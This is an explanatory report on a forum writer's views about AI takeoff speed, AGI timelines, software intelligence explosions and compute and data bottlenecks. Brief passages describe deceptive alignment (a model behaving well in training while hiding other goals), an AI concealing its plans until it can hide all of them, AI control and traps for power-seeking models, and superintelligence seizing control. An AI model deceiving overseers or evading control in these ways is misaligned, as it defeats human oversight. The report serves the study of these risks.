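# Noosphere89 on AI takeoff speed, timelines and bottlenecks

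## Who is Noosphere89, and what is the debate about takeoff and timelines?

Noosphere89 is the pseudonym of a prolific commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers and amateurs argue about the risks of advanced AI. Readers there know them mostly for claiming that alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, is easier than many on the forum believe. They have also written for years about when AI will reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can) and how fast it will improve after that. Their views on those questions fall between those of the old camps. They give a 40–50% chance that AI will improve its own software in a runaway loop, and in comments as "Sharmake" they predict a slowdown if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s.

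### The record

Noosphere89 has expressed nearly all of these views in comments rather than finished essays. The twenty posts that Noosphere89 published on LessWrong between April 2023 and April 2025 include ten questions to other readers and several links to other people's articles, and many deal with the theory of computation. In the only post whose title touches on takeoff, Noosphere89 asks whether "AI control" depends on there being no sudden explosion in ability. AI control is a research programme for getting useful work out of possibly hostile AI systems by watching and restricting them.

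Noosphere89 writes mostly in short form. The main exception is *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, a September 2024 essay on alignment that answers, point by point, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to human survival. Much of the essay consists of long quotations from writers Noosphere89 agrees with. Its main argument is that developers choose what a model learns from, so they can give it data about human values before it is able to deceive anyone, and can plant realistic traps that expose a model seeking power. Noosphere89 also argues that people can supervise systems smarter than themselves because checking work is far easier than producing it. Yudkowsky's list includes the claim that AI abilities will probably rise fast and break many safeguards at once. In reply, Noosphere89 does not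 dispute the speed, but argues that developers have much finer control over training than evolution had over humans. A reader could therefore accept Noosphere89's optimism about alignment and still expect a fast takeoff.

An account named "Sharmake" published the same essay on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. *All of Sharmake's Comments + Replies* also includes comments carried over from LessWrong. This report therefore treats the two accounts as one writer.

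Noosphere89's comments are easy to misread because they often make little sense without the remarks they answer. *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies*, the archived copy, cuts most entries off after a few lines and gives no dates, so readers have to date them from their contents. For instance, a batch that discusses new American tariffs on AI chips must come from about spring 2025. The archive also mixes in other people's comments. In one entry, Noosphere89 asks what the tariffs would do to a correspondent's forecasts. The unsigned estimate just below it, a delay of a month or two, is evidently the reply.

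Noosphere89 has dropped some of their earlier views, so quotations from them need dates. LessWrong lets writers mark a comment "no longer endorsed by its author", and Noosphere89 has done this to at least two. One, in their quick takes (short informal posts), argued that an AI near human level would struggle to improve its hardware, especially in secret. They reasoned that Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, leaves little room to beat the brain's 20 watts. The other, an early comment on the Alignment Forum (a companion site for technical work) listed in *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies*, blamed the failings of loss and reward functions, the scores that steer a model's training, for making alignment so hard by default. By 2023 they were writing long arguments for optimism, and they later retitled one of those to say that they did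 not endorse that version. In 2025, after the release of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, they wrote that the "alignment is very easy" hypothesis looked "a lot shakier".

Reposts and polls on the EA Forum can also mislead readers about Sharmake's views. Sharmake reposted in full an essay by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, whose median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about twenty years. Sharmake wrote only the summary at the top, and the opinions are Erdil's. In the forum's polls, users drag a slider, and the result appears above their comment as a percentage. Sharmake's "50% agree" on whether bioweapons are an existential risk is a slider position. In the comment below it, Sharmake calls such a risk improbable with current technology and impossible to rule out with future technology.

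### Date, speed and continuity

In AI forecasting, a timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines takeoff as the passage from roughly human-level AI to a superintelligence capable of controlling the fate of civilization. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, since someone can expect AGI in 2050 followed by a one-week takeoff, or AGI in 2028 followed by a decade of gradual change. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) forecasts several milestones, including the full automation of coding and the arrival of superintelligence, and the time between them gives the takeoff speed.

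A continuous takeoff has no sudden jumps, but it can still be over quickly. For example, if an AI's ability doubled steadily every month, it would grow without jumps, but after a year it would be about 4,000 times as great.

Writers have also measured takeoff speed in different ways, some by duration and some by economic growth. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped pioneer the training of models from human feedback, called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%.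 Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore means growth about six times as fast as today's, and if it lasts a few years, it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

### The sudden jump

Yudkowsky expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky thought that AI would go from human-like to unimaginably superintelligent in somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic version of this story, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is that a modest number of genes separates chimpanzees from humans, yet only humans build nuclear plants. He infers that there must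 be small changes in the design of a mind that pay off across many fields at once. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the impact. He also expected the intermediate systems to leave little trace in the economy, because regulators would hold useful products back and an AI able to hide most of its plans would wait until it could hide all of them. Finally, self-improvement is a feedback loop with a threshold, like the chain reaction in a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 times it grows about 22,000-fold over ten thousand generations.

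### The gradual ramp

Christiano thinks that a jump of this kind is possible but less likely, and Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone works out how to build something, somebody usually works out how to build a slightly worse version. A slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would itself transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as large, so growth should climb steeply before the most powerful systems exist. He responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that chimps gained little from a talent for science or technology, so evolution barely selected for it and an easy improvement could go unused for a very long time. AI companies are looking for exactly such improvements and will adopt each one as soon as they can. He also expects AI that is mediocre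 at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, so progress will already have begun to accelerate by the time the better systems arrive.

The weak point is the word "before", which gives an order of events but no durations. Yudkowsky was right to complain that Christiano's readers hear five years where the argument would be equally true of five days. Christiano also needs to assume that enough people and money are at work to fill in the intermediate steps, and he did so openly. When Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo, the Go program that leapt past its predecessors, Christiano replied that there had been too little interest in the field for smooth progress, and that an industry with trillions of dollars in it would produce fewer such surprises. Alexander mostly sided with Christiano. AI research looks to him like work that machines can take over in portions, and he thinks someone who predicts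 a cliff just out of sight after a thousand miles of gentle slope should offer some positive evidence for it.

Part of the debate is about which quantity to track. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a similar objection about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its score at predicting text continued an existing trend, but nobody could have predicted from that trend which new abilities would appear at which score. Christiano answered that he would happily make gradualist predictions about revenue, jobs or any other quantity Yudkowsky named. That seems a fair challenge, but it doesn't help much with abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure.

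How people should prepare depends on who is right. If takeoff is gradual, there is time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to involve governments, although many companies and states will be pursuing different goals. If it is sudden, any safety method has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error on comparable systems, and whoever builds the first such AI controls what happens next.

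### Why "slow" may mean sooner

Christiano's choice of the word "slow" has caused confusion ever since. Raemon (2024), in *'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'*, admitted to having long read it as a statement about calendar time. Christiano happened to expect a later AGI as well as a smoother takeoff, which made the two easy to confuse. But if AI starts to help with AI research while it is still mediocre, each improvement speeds up the next, and superintelligence arrives earlier than it would if AI contributed nothing to its own development until one late breakthrough. The "slow" world is also stranger before superintelligence arrives. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* draws both scenarios on the same graph, and the gradual curve is higher at every point.

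Yudkowsky had rejected this framing in the 2021 debate. He said that gradualists usually expect superintelligence later than he does, so counting from 2021 they also expect the large effects later, and that drawing the curves to a common endpoint hides this. He has a point about the drawing, but Raemon's argument still holds because early help with research moves the endpoint itself. Raemon held only weakly, though, that smooth takeoffs would be faster on average. Raemon asked people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or "soft" and "hard", and thought "continuous" was accurate but too long to catch on.

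### How developers train and measure models

Noosphere89's arguments are mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and they assume some knowledge of how companies make them. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text and other data. After each error, the training process adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The errors shrink in a regular way as developers add data, computing power ("compute") and model size, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. In a reply to Sharmake, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that people often confuse this law with how much more compute companies put into pre-training each year, or with how much practical benefit each tenfold increase brings. Both could decline while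 the law held perfectly.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. This is easiest where a computer can check the result. Seth Herd, another LessWrong commenter, told Noosphere89 that OpenAI's o1 and o3 had partly learned to manage a long train of thought this way, but had mastered the skill only in the narrow areas where answers could be checked.

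Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model. A company can spend it on longer reasoning about one problem or on more copies working in parallel, and the chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it. This leads to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research on a roughly fixed stock of chips and each software improvement makes these AI researchers better or more numerous. On LessWrong, "FOOM" sometimes loosely means any takeoff, but Noosphere89 uses it for this software loop.

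AI progress is often measured by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In early 2025, forum members generally took the horizon to be doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a model that can do one-hour tasks would take a little over four years to reach tasks that take a person a full working month. However, the horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of that year, but only for work that is easy to check and needs little originality.

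## How fast does Noosphere89 think AI could improve itself?

By 2025, Noosphere89 thought a software explosion was almost as likely as not if AI first took over all AI research. Their early comments were more sceptical. The answer depends mainly on how quickly new software ideas get harder to find and how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and nobody has measured either well.

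### The early view

In an early comment on the Alignment Forum, Noosphere89 wrote that "Foom is probably not going to happen" but that this hardly changed the total risk. The comment is undated, but its position near the bottom of a list that seems to run from newest to oldest suggests about 2022. At the time, they worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while keeping other goals. If that is the normal outcome, a slow takeoff gives people little useful warning, because each system along the way looks safe. They also didn't expect AI to stay near human level. In another early comment, they called capability gaps of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) "pretty likely".

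Noosphere89 made their argument about hardware, which they have since disowned, in a discussion under their quick takes, also undated. They had suggested stopping early AIs from changing their own source code, and a reader replied that an AI could instead write a better successor for a different computer. Noosphere89 answered that Landauer's principle leaves chips little room to beat the brain, and that software is easier to improve anyway because it is virtual. The reader pointed out that this didn't address the objection, because the successor could run on ordinary chips.

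Yudkowsky and Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong writer, also disagreed about how close the brain is to the physical limit on energy efficiency. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. How close the brain comes to that limit depends on how many erasures its work requires. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. *Brain Efficiency* explains that this matters for takeoff because, if he is right, chips should have roughly that much room to improve. Cannell replied that a synapse performs an analogue multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a binary switch, and that most of the energy goes on moving signals. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues against Cannell.

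Even if Cannell was right, Noosphere89's conclusion was too strong. They put human-made devices two to three orders of magnitude behind the brain, so chips could improve a hundredfold to a thousandfold before matching it. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm and about six in total as it nears Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow further gains.

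### The 2025 estimate

Noosphere89 returned to the subject on 29 March 2025, this time defining FOOM as the software loop, which needs no better hardware. Under this definition, each improvement is more than enough to produce the next and software is far from its limits, so AI becomes orders of magnitude smarter within months or weeks. They gave "something like" this a 40–50% chance if AI research is automated. The overall chance is lower because the automation has to happen first.

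The change is smaller than it looks. A 45% estimate is consistent with saying that something will probably not happen, and the early comment did not define FOOM, which may have meant a jump within days. Noosphere89's reasoning changed more clearly, from the limits of hardware to how much software could still improve.

Noosphere89 used Forethought's figures to estimate the room for improvement. A human brain does very roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years. They assumed that training an AI able to automate AI research would take about 10^29. Since people learn with five orders of magnitude less computation, Noosphere89 counted those five as available "for free". Their median estimate for the total was eight orders of magnitude, with a range of four to twelve. Forethought puts the likely gain from software higher, at about 13. Noosphere89 counted only gains in training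 efficiency and left out gains from running AI more efficiently, which may explain part of the gap.

A newborn's brain comes with a learning system that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the 10^24 figure doesn't include the evolutionary search that produced it. So although human learning is good evidence that a far more efficient method exists, it is weaker evidence that researchers with a fixed stock of chips could find one in a few months.

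### When improvement feeds on itself

Whether progress speeds up or dies away depends on a number called r. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, defines it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the simplest case, software "doubles" when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. Once AI does all the research, those copies are the research workforce.

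Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 1, the workforce grows as fast as the problems get harder, so every later doubling also takes a month, and ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, take ten months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the last, and ten take a little over six months. At r = 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and ten take about two years. AI still helps with its own development when r is below 1, but with chips held fixed, progress keeps slowing.

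Davidson's median for r is 1.2. He started from Epoch AI's analysis of image-recognition software, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. He doubled this to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces smarter models, and raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after pre-training. He then adjusted for a world in which the stock of chips has stopped growing. He lowered the estimate to 3 because researchers there cannot keep adding experiments, and to 1.7 because they lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, he lowered it to 1.2 because ideas should get harder to find as software nears its physical limits.

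Several of these steps are guesses, and Davidson's range for r is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6. He spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1. Noosphere89 did not explain their own estimate of 40–50%, but accepting Davidson's range and subtracting something for the risk that chips become a hard limit would give roughly that figure. In spring 2025 they told Davidson that the numbers for r were "way too uncertain" to be much use, especially for predicting speed, and asked for estimates from more kinds of data. They also asked how long it would take to find out whether compute or better algorithms drive most progress. Davidson had already said this was very hard to determine, because companies have been adding chips and researchers at the same time.

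Later estimates of r still fall on both sides of 1. If research effort is measured by published papers, the central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though the margins of error are wide. OpenAI's growth since late 2022 suggests a lower value. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models rose about threefold. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input, output grew slightly more slowly than input, and r is just under 1. If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour, the other third, can grow, and r drops to about 0.3.

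That would rule out an explosion, except that the calculation leaves out the benefit of smarter models. Davidson's two upward adjustments would nearly triple the figure, to about 0.9. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many extra researchers a gain in intelligence is equivalent to, and nobody has good data on that.

### Can researchers replace chips?

AI research relies largely on experiments, which need chips, so a million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Noosphere89 also asked Davidson for a better estimate of how far labour can replace compute, which they thought would largely determine whether an explosion could sustain itself.

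Economists often describe such cases with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the stock of chips, L is research labour, human or artificial, and α is the weight on chips. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. A company that spends its money well buys chips and labour until the last dollar spent on each brings the same progress. Under the formula, its ratio of chips to labour is proportional to the relative price of labour raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ). Economists call that exponent the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), so ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

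Noosphere89 passed on Natalia Coelho's correction, made on social media, that a published range of 0.45 to 0.87 referred to σ, not ρ. The corresponding values of ρ are 1 − 1/0.45 = −1.22 and 1 − 1/0.87 = −0.15. Noosphere89 proposed this range of ρ as a starting point for software, to be adjusted as evidence came in. They also quoted Tamay Besiroglu, who had noticed that software and hardware have improved at similar rates in several fields, a hint that each depends on the other.

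A negative ρ puts a ceiling on the speed of progress. If K is 1, both inputs have equal weight, and L grows without limit, then L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ), or 2^(1/|ρ|). That limit is how many times faster than today software could improve with unlimited researchers of any ability and no new chips.

| σ | ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −1.22 | 1.8 times |
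| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | about 100 times |
| 1 | 0 | no ceiling |

A small change in ρ thus determines whether AI could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. Davidson uses an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms have made pre-training ten times more efficient about every two years. At that rate, the five orders of magnitude in Noosphere89's comparison with people would take ten years. Fitting them into one year requires progress ten times as fast on average, which is impossible if ρ is below about −0.3. Epoch's own argument against an explosion used −0.4, from a study of American factories.

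In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that estimates from factories are a poor guide. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. They also tend to cover short periods. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks. Davidson also finds the implied ceilings hard to believe, because unlimited talent could do so much by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early.

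Davidson settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would bring five orders of magnitude within a year despite the shortage of chips. That is a little below Noosphere89's figure for a more loosely defined event. Davidson says the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference in the early stages. But the difference seems large for anyone trying to prepare, because under the formula a thousand times as much labour speeds up progress about tenfold at −0.2 and about thirty-two-fold at 0.

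A reader then objected to the formula itself, and Davidson called the core of the objection compelling. In the thirteen years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, the compute available for experiments varied by about eight orders of magnitude and human research labour by only three or four, yet companies keep buying more chips. If compute and labour were strong complements, labour would by now be so scarce relative to chips that more chips would add almost nothing, and companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as these got cheaper. Davidson took this as further reason to put ρ above −0.2.

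He thought the objection was weaker, however, if the relevant input is the number of experiments near the frontier, say those using 1% of the compute of the largest training run. Training runs have grown at least as fast as the total supply of compute, so that number has not risen over the decade. Wage, staffing and compute data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for 2014–2024 give very different values of σ depending on which input is used. The estimates are based on how far the companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to staff. With raw compute as the input, σ is about 2.6, which means that labour replaces chips easily and there is no ceiling. With near-frontier experiments as the input, σ is −0.1, which is impossible but within the margin of error of zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The economists who did the calculation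 preferred the second version. They had to guess many of the salaries, and assumed that the ratio of research compute to training compute is the same at every company.

Better software might ease the bottleneck even then, because it lets the same chips run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. With both inputs growing, an explosion could follow even if neither can replace the other. But this fails if researchers must always test ideas on models near the size of the latest one, since those models grow as efficiency improves. The main crux is therefore how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. A laboratory could test this by giving teams different compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

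### Thinking faster than people

Noosphere89 also expects AI researchers to think much faster than human ones. In a comment on the EA Forum, Sharmake put the speed advantage at 50 to 1,000 times, with a median somewhere from 100 to 500. A year of human thought would take under four days at 100 times human speed and about eighteen hours at 500 times. The same comment lists a second lasting advantage, which is that more compute or better software can provide more AI researchers almost at once, whereas people take decades to raise and train.

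A hundredfold advantage in thinking speed makes research less than a hundred times faster, because some steps cannot be sped up. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Noosphere89 used it in an early comment to argue against "cyborgism", which aims to get more out of AI by keeping humans closely involved. One reader illustrated the law with a cake, which a hundred cooks can mix quickly but which still needs half an hour in the oven. The law also applies to AI that has to wait for experiments. If a tenth of research time goes on training runs whose length is fixed, thinking 100 times faster makes research about nine times faster, and thinking 500 times faster makes it less than ten times faster. Within Noosphere89's range, the exact speed of thought matters much less than how far AI can shorten or avoid the waiting.

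### Takeoff under a new paradigm

All these estimates assume that the AI doing the research resembles today's language models. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, closer in design to the brain, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in mid-2025 that progress usually comes in steps and that the record of language models says something about the pace of whatever replaces them. (A figure in that exchange, a 3% chance that a small team with little compute goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, is Greenblatt's.)

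Noosphere89 took a position between the two in their reply. They thought language models were a weaker guide than Greenblatt did, partly because these models do well on tasks that need little long-term context. They therefore tentatively expected takeoff under a new paradigm to be faster "by some margin", though they still found a slow one plausible. They agreed with Greenblatt that the new systems would improve step by step, with memory and continual learning working badly at first, and that developers would first reach AGI with a great deal of compute, even if it eventually needed very little. In that low-compute case, they imagined training would take 10^18 operations or fewer, at most a millionth of their figure for a human lifetime.

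If the first AGI needs a lot of compute, there should be some warning, since only a few companies could afford it and other people would notice the data centres, but the rest of takeoff could still be fast. If the first AGI takes 10^29 operations to train and the best possible one takes 10^18, better software could reduce training compute by eleven orders of magnitude, near the top of Noosphere89's range of four to twelve. The more compute the first version needs compared with the best one, the longer a software explosion could run on existing chips.

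## When does Noosphere89 expect AGI, and why might progress slow in the early 2030s?

In spring 2025, Noosphere89 thought AI that can automate all AI research would probably arrive in the 2030s. They expected the odds of AGI arriving soon to fall if it had not come by the early 2030s, because companies could no longer add computing power as fast. By November 2026, some prominent forecasters expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, before any such slowdown could matter much.

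### From short timelines to the 2030s

In an early reply on the EA Forum, Noosphere89, writing as Sharmake, "drastically" disagreed that timelines would be long. The reply is undated, but the comments around it suggest it was written between late 2023 and autumn 2024. In a later comment, probably from autumn 2024, they partly took this back. They wrote that AGI might still come very soon, but that dates after 2030 were "reasonably plausible". They had also become less sure that the public would notice. They expected the gap between public models and companies' internal ones to widen, and cut their estimate of a strong societal response from 80–90% to 45–60%.

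Around the start of March 2025, Noosphere89 described AGI between roughly 2030 and 2045 as "relatively soon". The range was a condition in an argument about whether AI could take over alignment research in time, so it mainly shows what Noosphere89 counted as soon, not when they expected AGI. A month later, they said progress might slow in the early 2030s because of tariffs and the time needed to scale up new ideas. They did not think AGI itself was especially difficult.

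At the end of April, *Three polls* (Tremlett, 2025) asked EA Forum users whether AGI by 2028 was more likely than not. Sharmake voted "40% disagree", which is not a probability. Another voter pointed out that the question already sets a 50% threshold, so anybody below it could reasonably drag the slider all the way to "disagree". Sharmake's comment is more informative. They called AGI by 2028 plausible, but thought too many things had to go right for 2028 to be their median. The poll also used a weak definition of AGI, which required a model to pass a Turing test, solve some language puzzles, do well in school mathematics and learn an old Atari game. One voter said they would not be surprised if existing models already met it. Sharmake probably had a stronger definition in mind.

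Noosphere89's forecast changed modestly during 2024. The 2025 statements are consistent with each other: a fair chance of AGI by 2028, a median some time later, and a long tail. Noosphere89 also added a reason for the long tail in 2025.

### Why growth in compute should slow

Sharmake gave that reason while discussing their repost of *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, in which Erdil (2025) noted that opinions ranged from two or three years to more than a century. According to Sharmake, compute for AI had grown so fast because Nvidia and the chip factories had switched capacity from other customers to AI companies, which they can do only once. Sharmake expected the trend to end between 2027 and 2033, and the odds of reaching AGI soon to drop "quite a bit" after that.

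The fullest version of the argument is by Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer whom Noosphere89 often cites. In the comments on Nesov (2025), *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader divided the growth of training compute into three parts. Chips were improving 1.35-fold a year, factories were making 1.65 times as many AI chips each year, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run was growing 1.5-fold a year. Together, these multiplied training compute by about 3.3 a year. But AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Using all of them would multiply output by ten or twenty, and further growth would then require new factories. The share of chips used in one training run also can't keep rising indefinitely. After that, the reader expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, so training compute would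 grow about 1.56-fold a year.

Nesov accepted roughly the same figure for 2028–2045, multiplying 1.1-fold growth in investment by 1.4-fold growth in compute per dollar. This is probably the source of the 1.55-fold rate to which Sharmake expects progress to slow. Sharmake called it the "prior compute trend" in efficiency, but Nesov used it to forecast total compute, including the output of new factories.

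If compute grows three- to fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes between 3.3 and 4.2 years, compared with 10.5 years at 1.55-fold growth. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute had a 20% chance of producing AGI, the chance would be about 11% a year at 3.5-fold growth and about 4% at 1.55-fold. AGI would remain possible after the slowdown, but it would be much less likely to arrive in any given year.

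Another of Nesov's readers thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not obviously slow until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn how to use the chips they already have. Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing compute, and a software explosion could bypass the limit entirely.

### The funding limit

Nesov's own argument is mainly about money. The table shows Nesov's estimates for the largest training systems. The 2028 and 2030 figures are extrapolated from the trend.

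| Year | Cost of the system | Operations in one training run | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | not given | 2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 2024 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 | 200 |
| 2028 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 | 2,500 |
| 2030 | $770 billion | not given | not given |

Nesov considered $140 billion "borderline plausible" and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The computing speed of these systems would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050, or until about 2045 at 1.55-fold a year.

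Long construction times are another reason progress might slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Data centres that need more than a gigawatt of power also usually take several years. Crusoe planned to expand its site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction, but Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four or five years. If companies wait to see whether one generation of models pays off before they invest in the next, longer construction times slow growth even when there is plenty of money.

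Noosphere89 also worried that progress could be interrupted much earlier. In April 2025, the United States announced a 32% tariff on goods from Taiwan that exempted semiconductors but apparently not finished AI processors. Noosphere89 thought this could push timelines past 2030 if companies could no longer afford many new chips. The reply was that compute grew by a little under ten times a year in the scenario under discussion, so a 32% price rise would cause a delay of only one or two months. That estimate is right, since buying 1/1.32 as much compute sets a company back about six weeks at tenfold annual growth, and under three months at Nesov's slower 3.55-fold rate. After the slowdown, when compute grows 1.55-fold a year, the same price rise would cause a delay of nearly eight months.

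Noosphere89 then said that their real concern was a recession, which would reduce investment in AI. Ryan Greenblatt answered that this concern didn't particularly depend on tariffs on processors. At about the same time, Noosphere89 predicted that a tariff recession would slow AI progress for at least a year and perhaps four or five. Nesov persuaded them that the tariffs themselves would only slightly delay progress, since scaling would reach the funding limit in 2027–2029 anyway, but they still worried about a recession. The slowdown they feared had not come by February 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported about $700 billion of AI infrastructure spending by big technology companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered this spending only the beginning.

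### The data wall

In mid-2025, during their exchange with Greenblatt about new paradigms, Noosphere89 gave a second reason to expect a slowdown. Greenblatt had said if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that developers will have reached it, or at least full automation of AI research, basically by scaling up language models. Noosphere89 wanted to move the cutoff to 2030 or 2032. They argued that by then, more compute would require new factories, and developers would be running out of easily available text for pre-training. They thought that if language models had not automated AI research by that date, this would be strong evidence that AI needed a new paradigm.

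Nesov thinks the text could run out sooner. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token (a word or fragment of a word). They need less compute to reach a given quality, but more data. An ordinary model trains most efficiently on perhaps 40 tokens per weight. For a mixture that uses one thirty-second of its weights at a time, Nesov suggests 240 tokens per weight in use. A training run on the 2026 system would then need 400 trillion tokens, and one on the 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion.

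The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion tokens. Repeating text up to five times is nearly as good as having new text, and repeating it up to fifteen times still helps somewhat, so 40 trillion tokens can be about as useful as 200 trillion new ones, which is half of what the 2026 run needs. Developers could also build less sparse models, which need less text, or train on video. One reader objected that large datasets already contain many versions of the same facts. If so, repeating them may help less than the experiments on smaller datasets suggest.

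The wall is therefore a gradual rise in cost, and its timing depends on the model's design. Noosphere89 thought that without new data, simple scaling would need at least two decades, and that researchers might find more data-efficient methods before then.

### Has pre-training already stalled?

Toby Ord argued in a series of EA Forum posts that the slowdown had already begun. He wrote that the growth of pre-training, the most important trend in modern AI, had "stalled out" in the previous year or two. Sharmake disagreed "immensely" with this view.

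Their dispute was mostly about GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released in early 2025 that disappointed many people. Sharmake argued that it was a smaller step than its name suggested. Scaling laws had always been weak, with each equal gain requiring many times more compute, and the impressive jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had taken about a hundredfold increase. GPT-4.5 used closer to ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Elsewhere Sharmake said fifteen times and admitted to having no source, but Nesov's figures for 2022 and 2024 give exactly that ratio. On this view, the next hundredfold step would arrive only between 2028 and 2030. Nesov's figures put it on the systems of 2026 if measured from GPT-4, or in about 2028 if measured from GPT-4.5.

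Yarrow Bouchard, another forum user, replied that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, thought the gains from scaling pre-training had plateaued, and that engineers at OpenAI and Meta had told reporters they were disappointed. Their disappointment shows that insiders expected more from the extra compute, but not whether the returns had fallen or the expectations had been too high.

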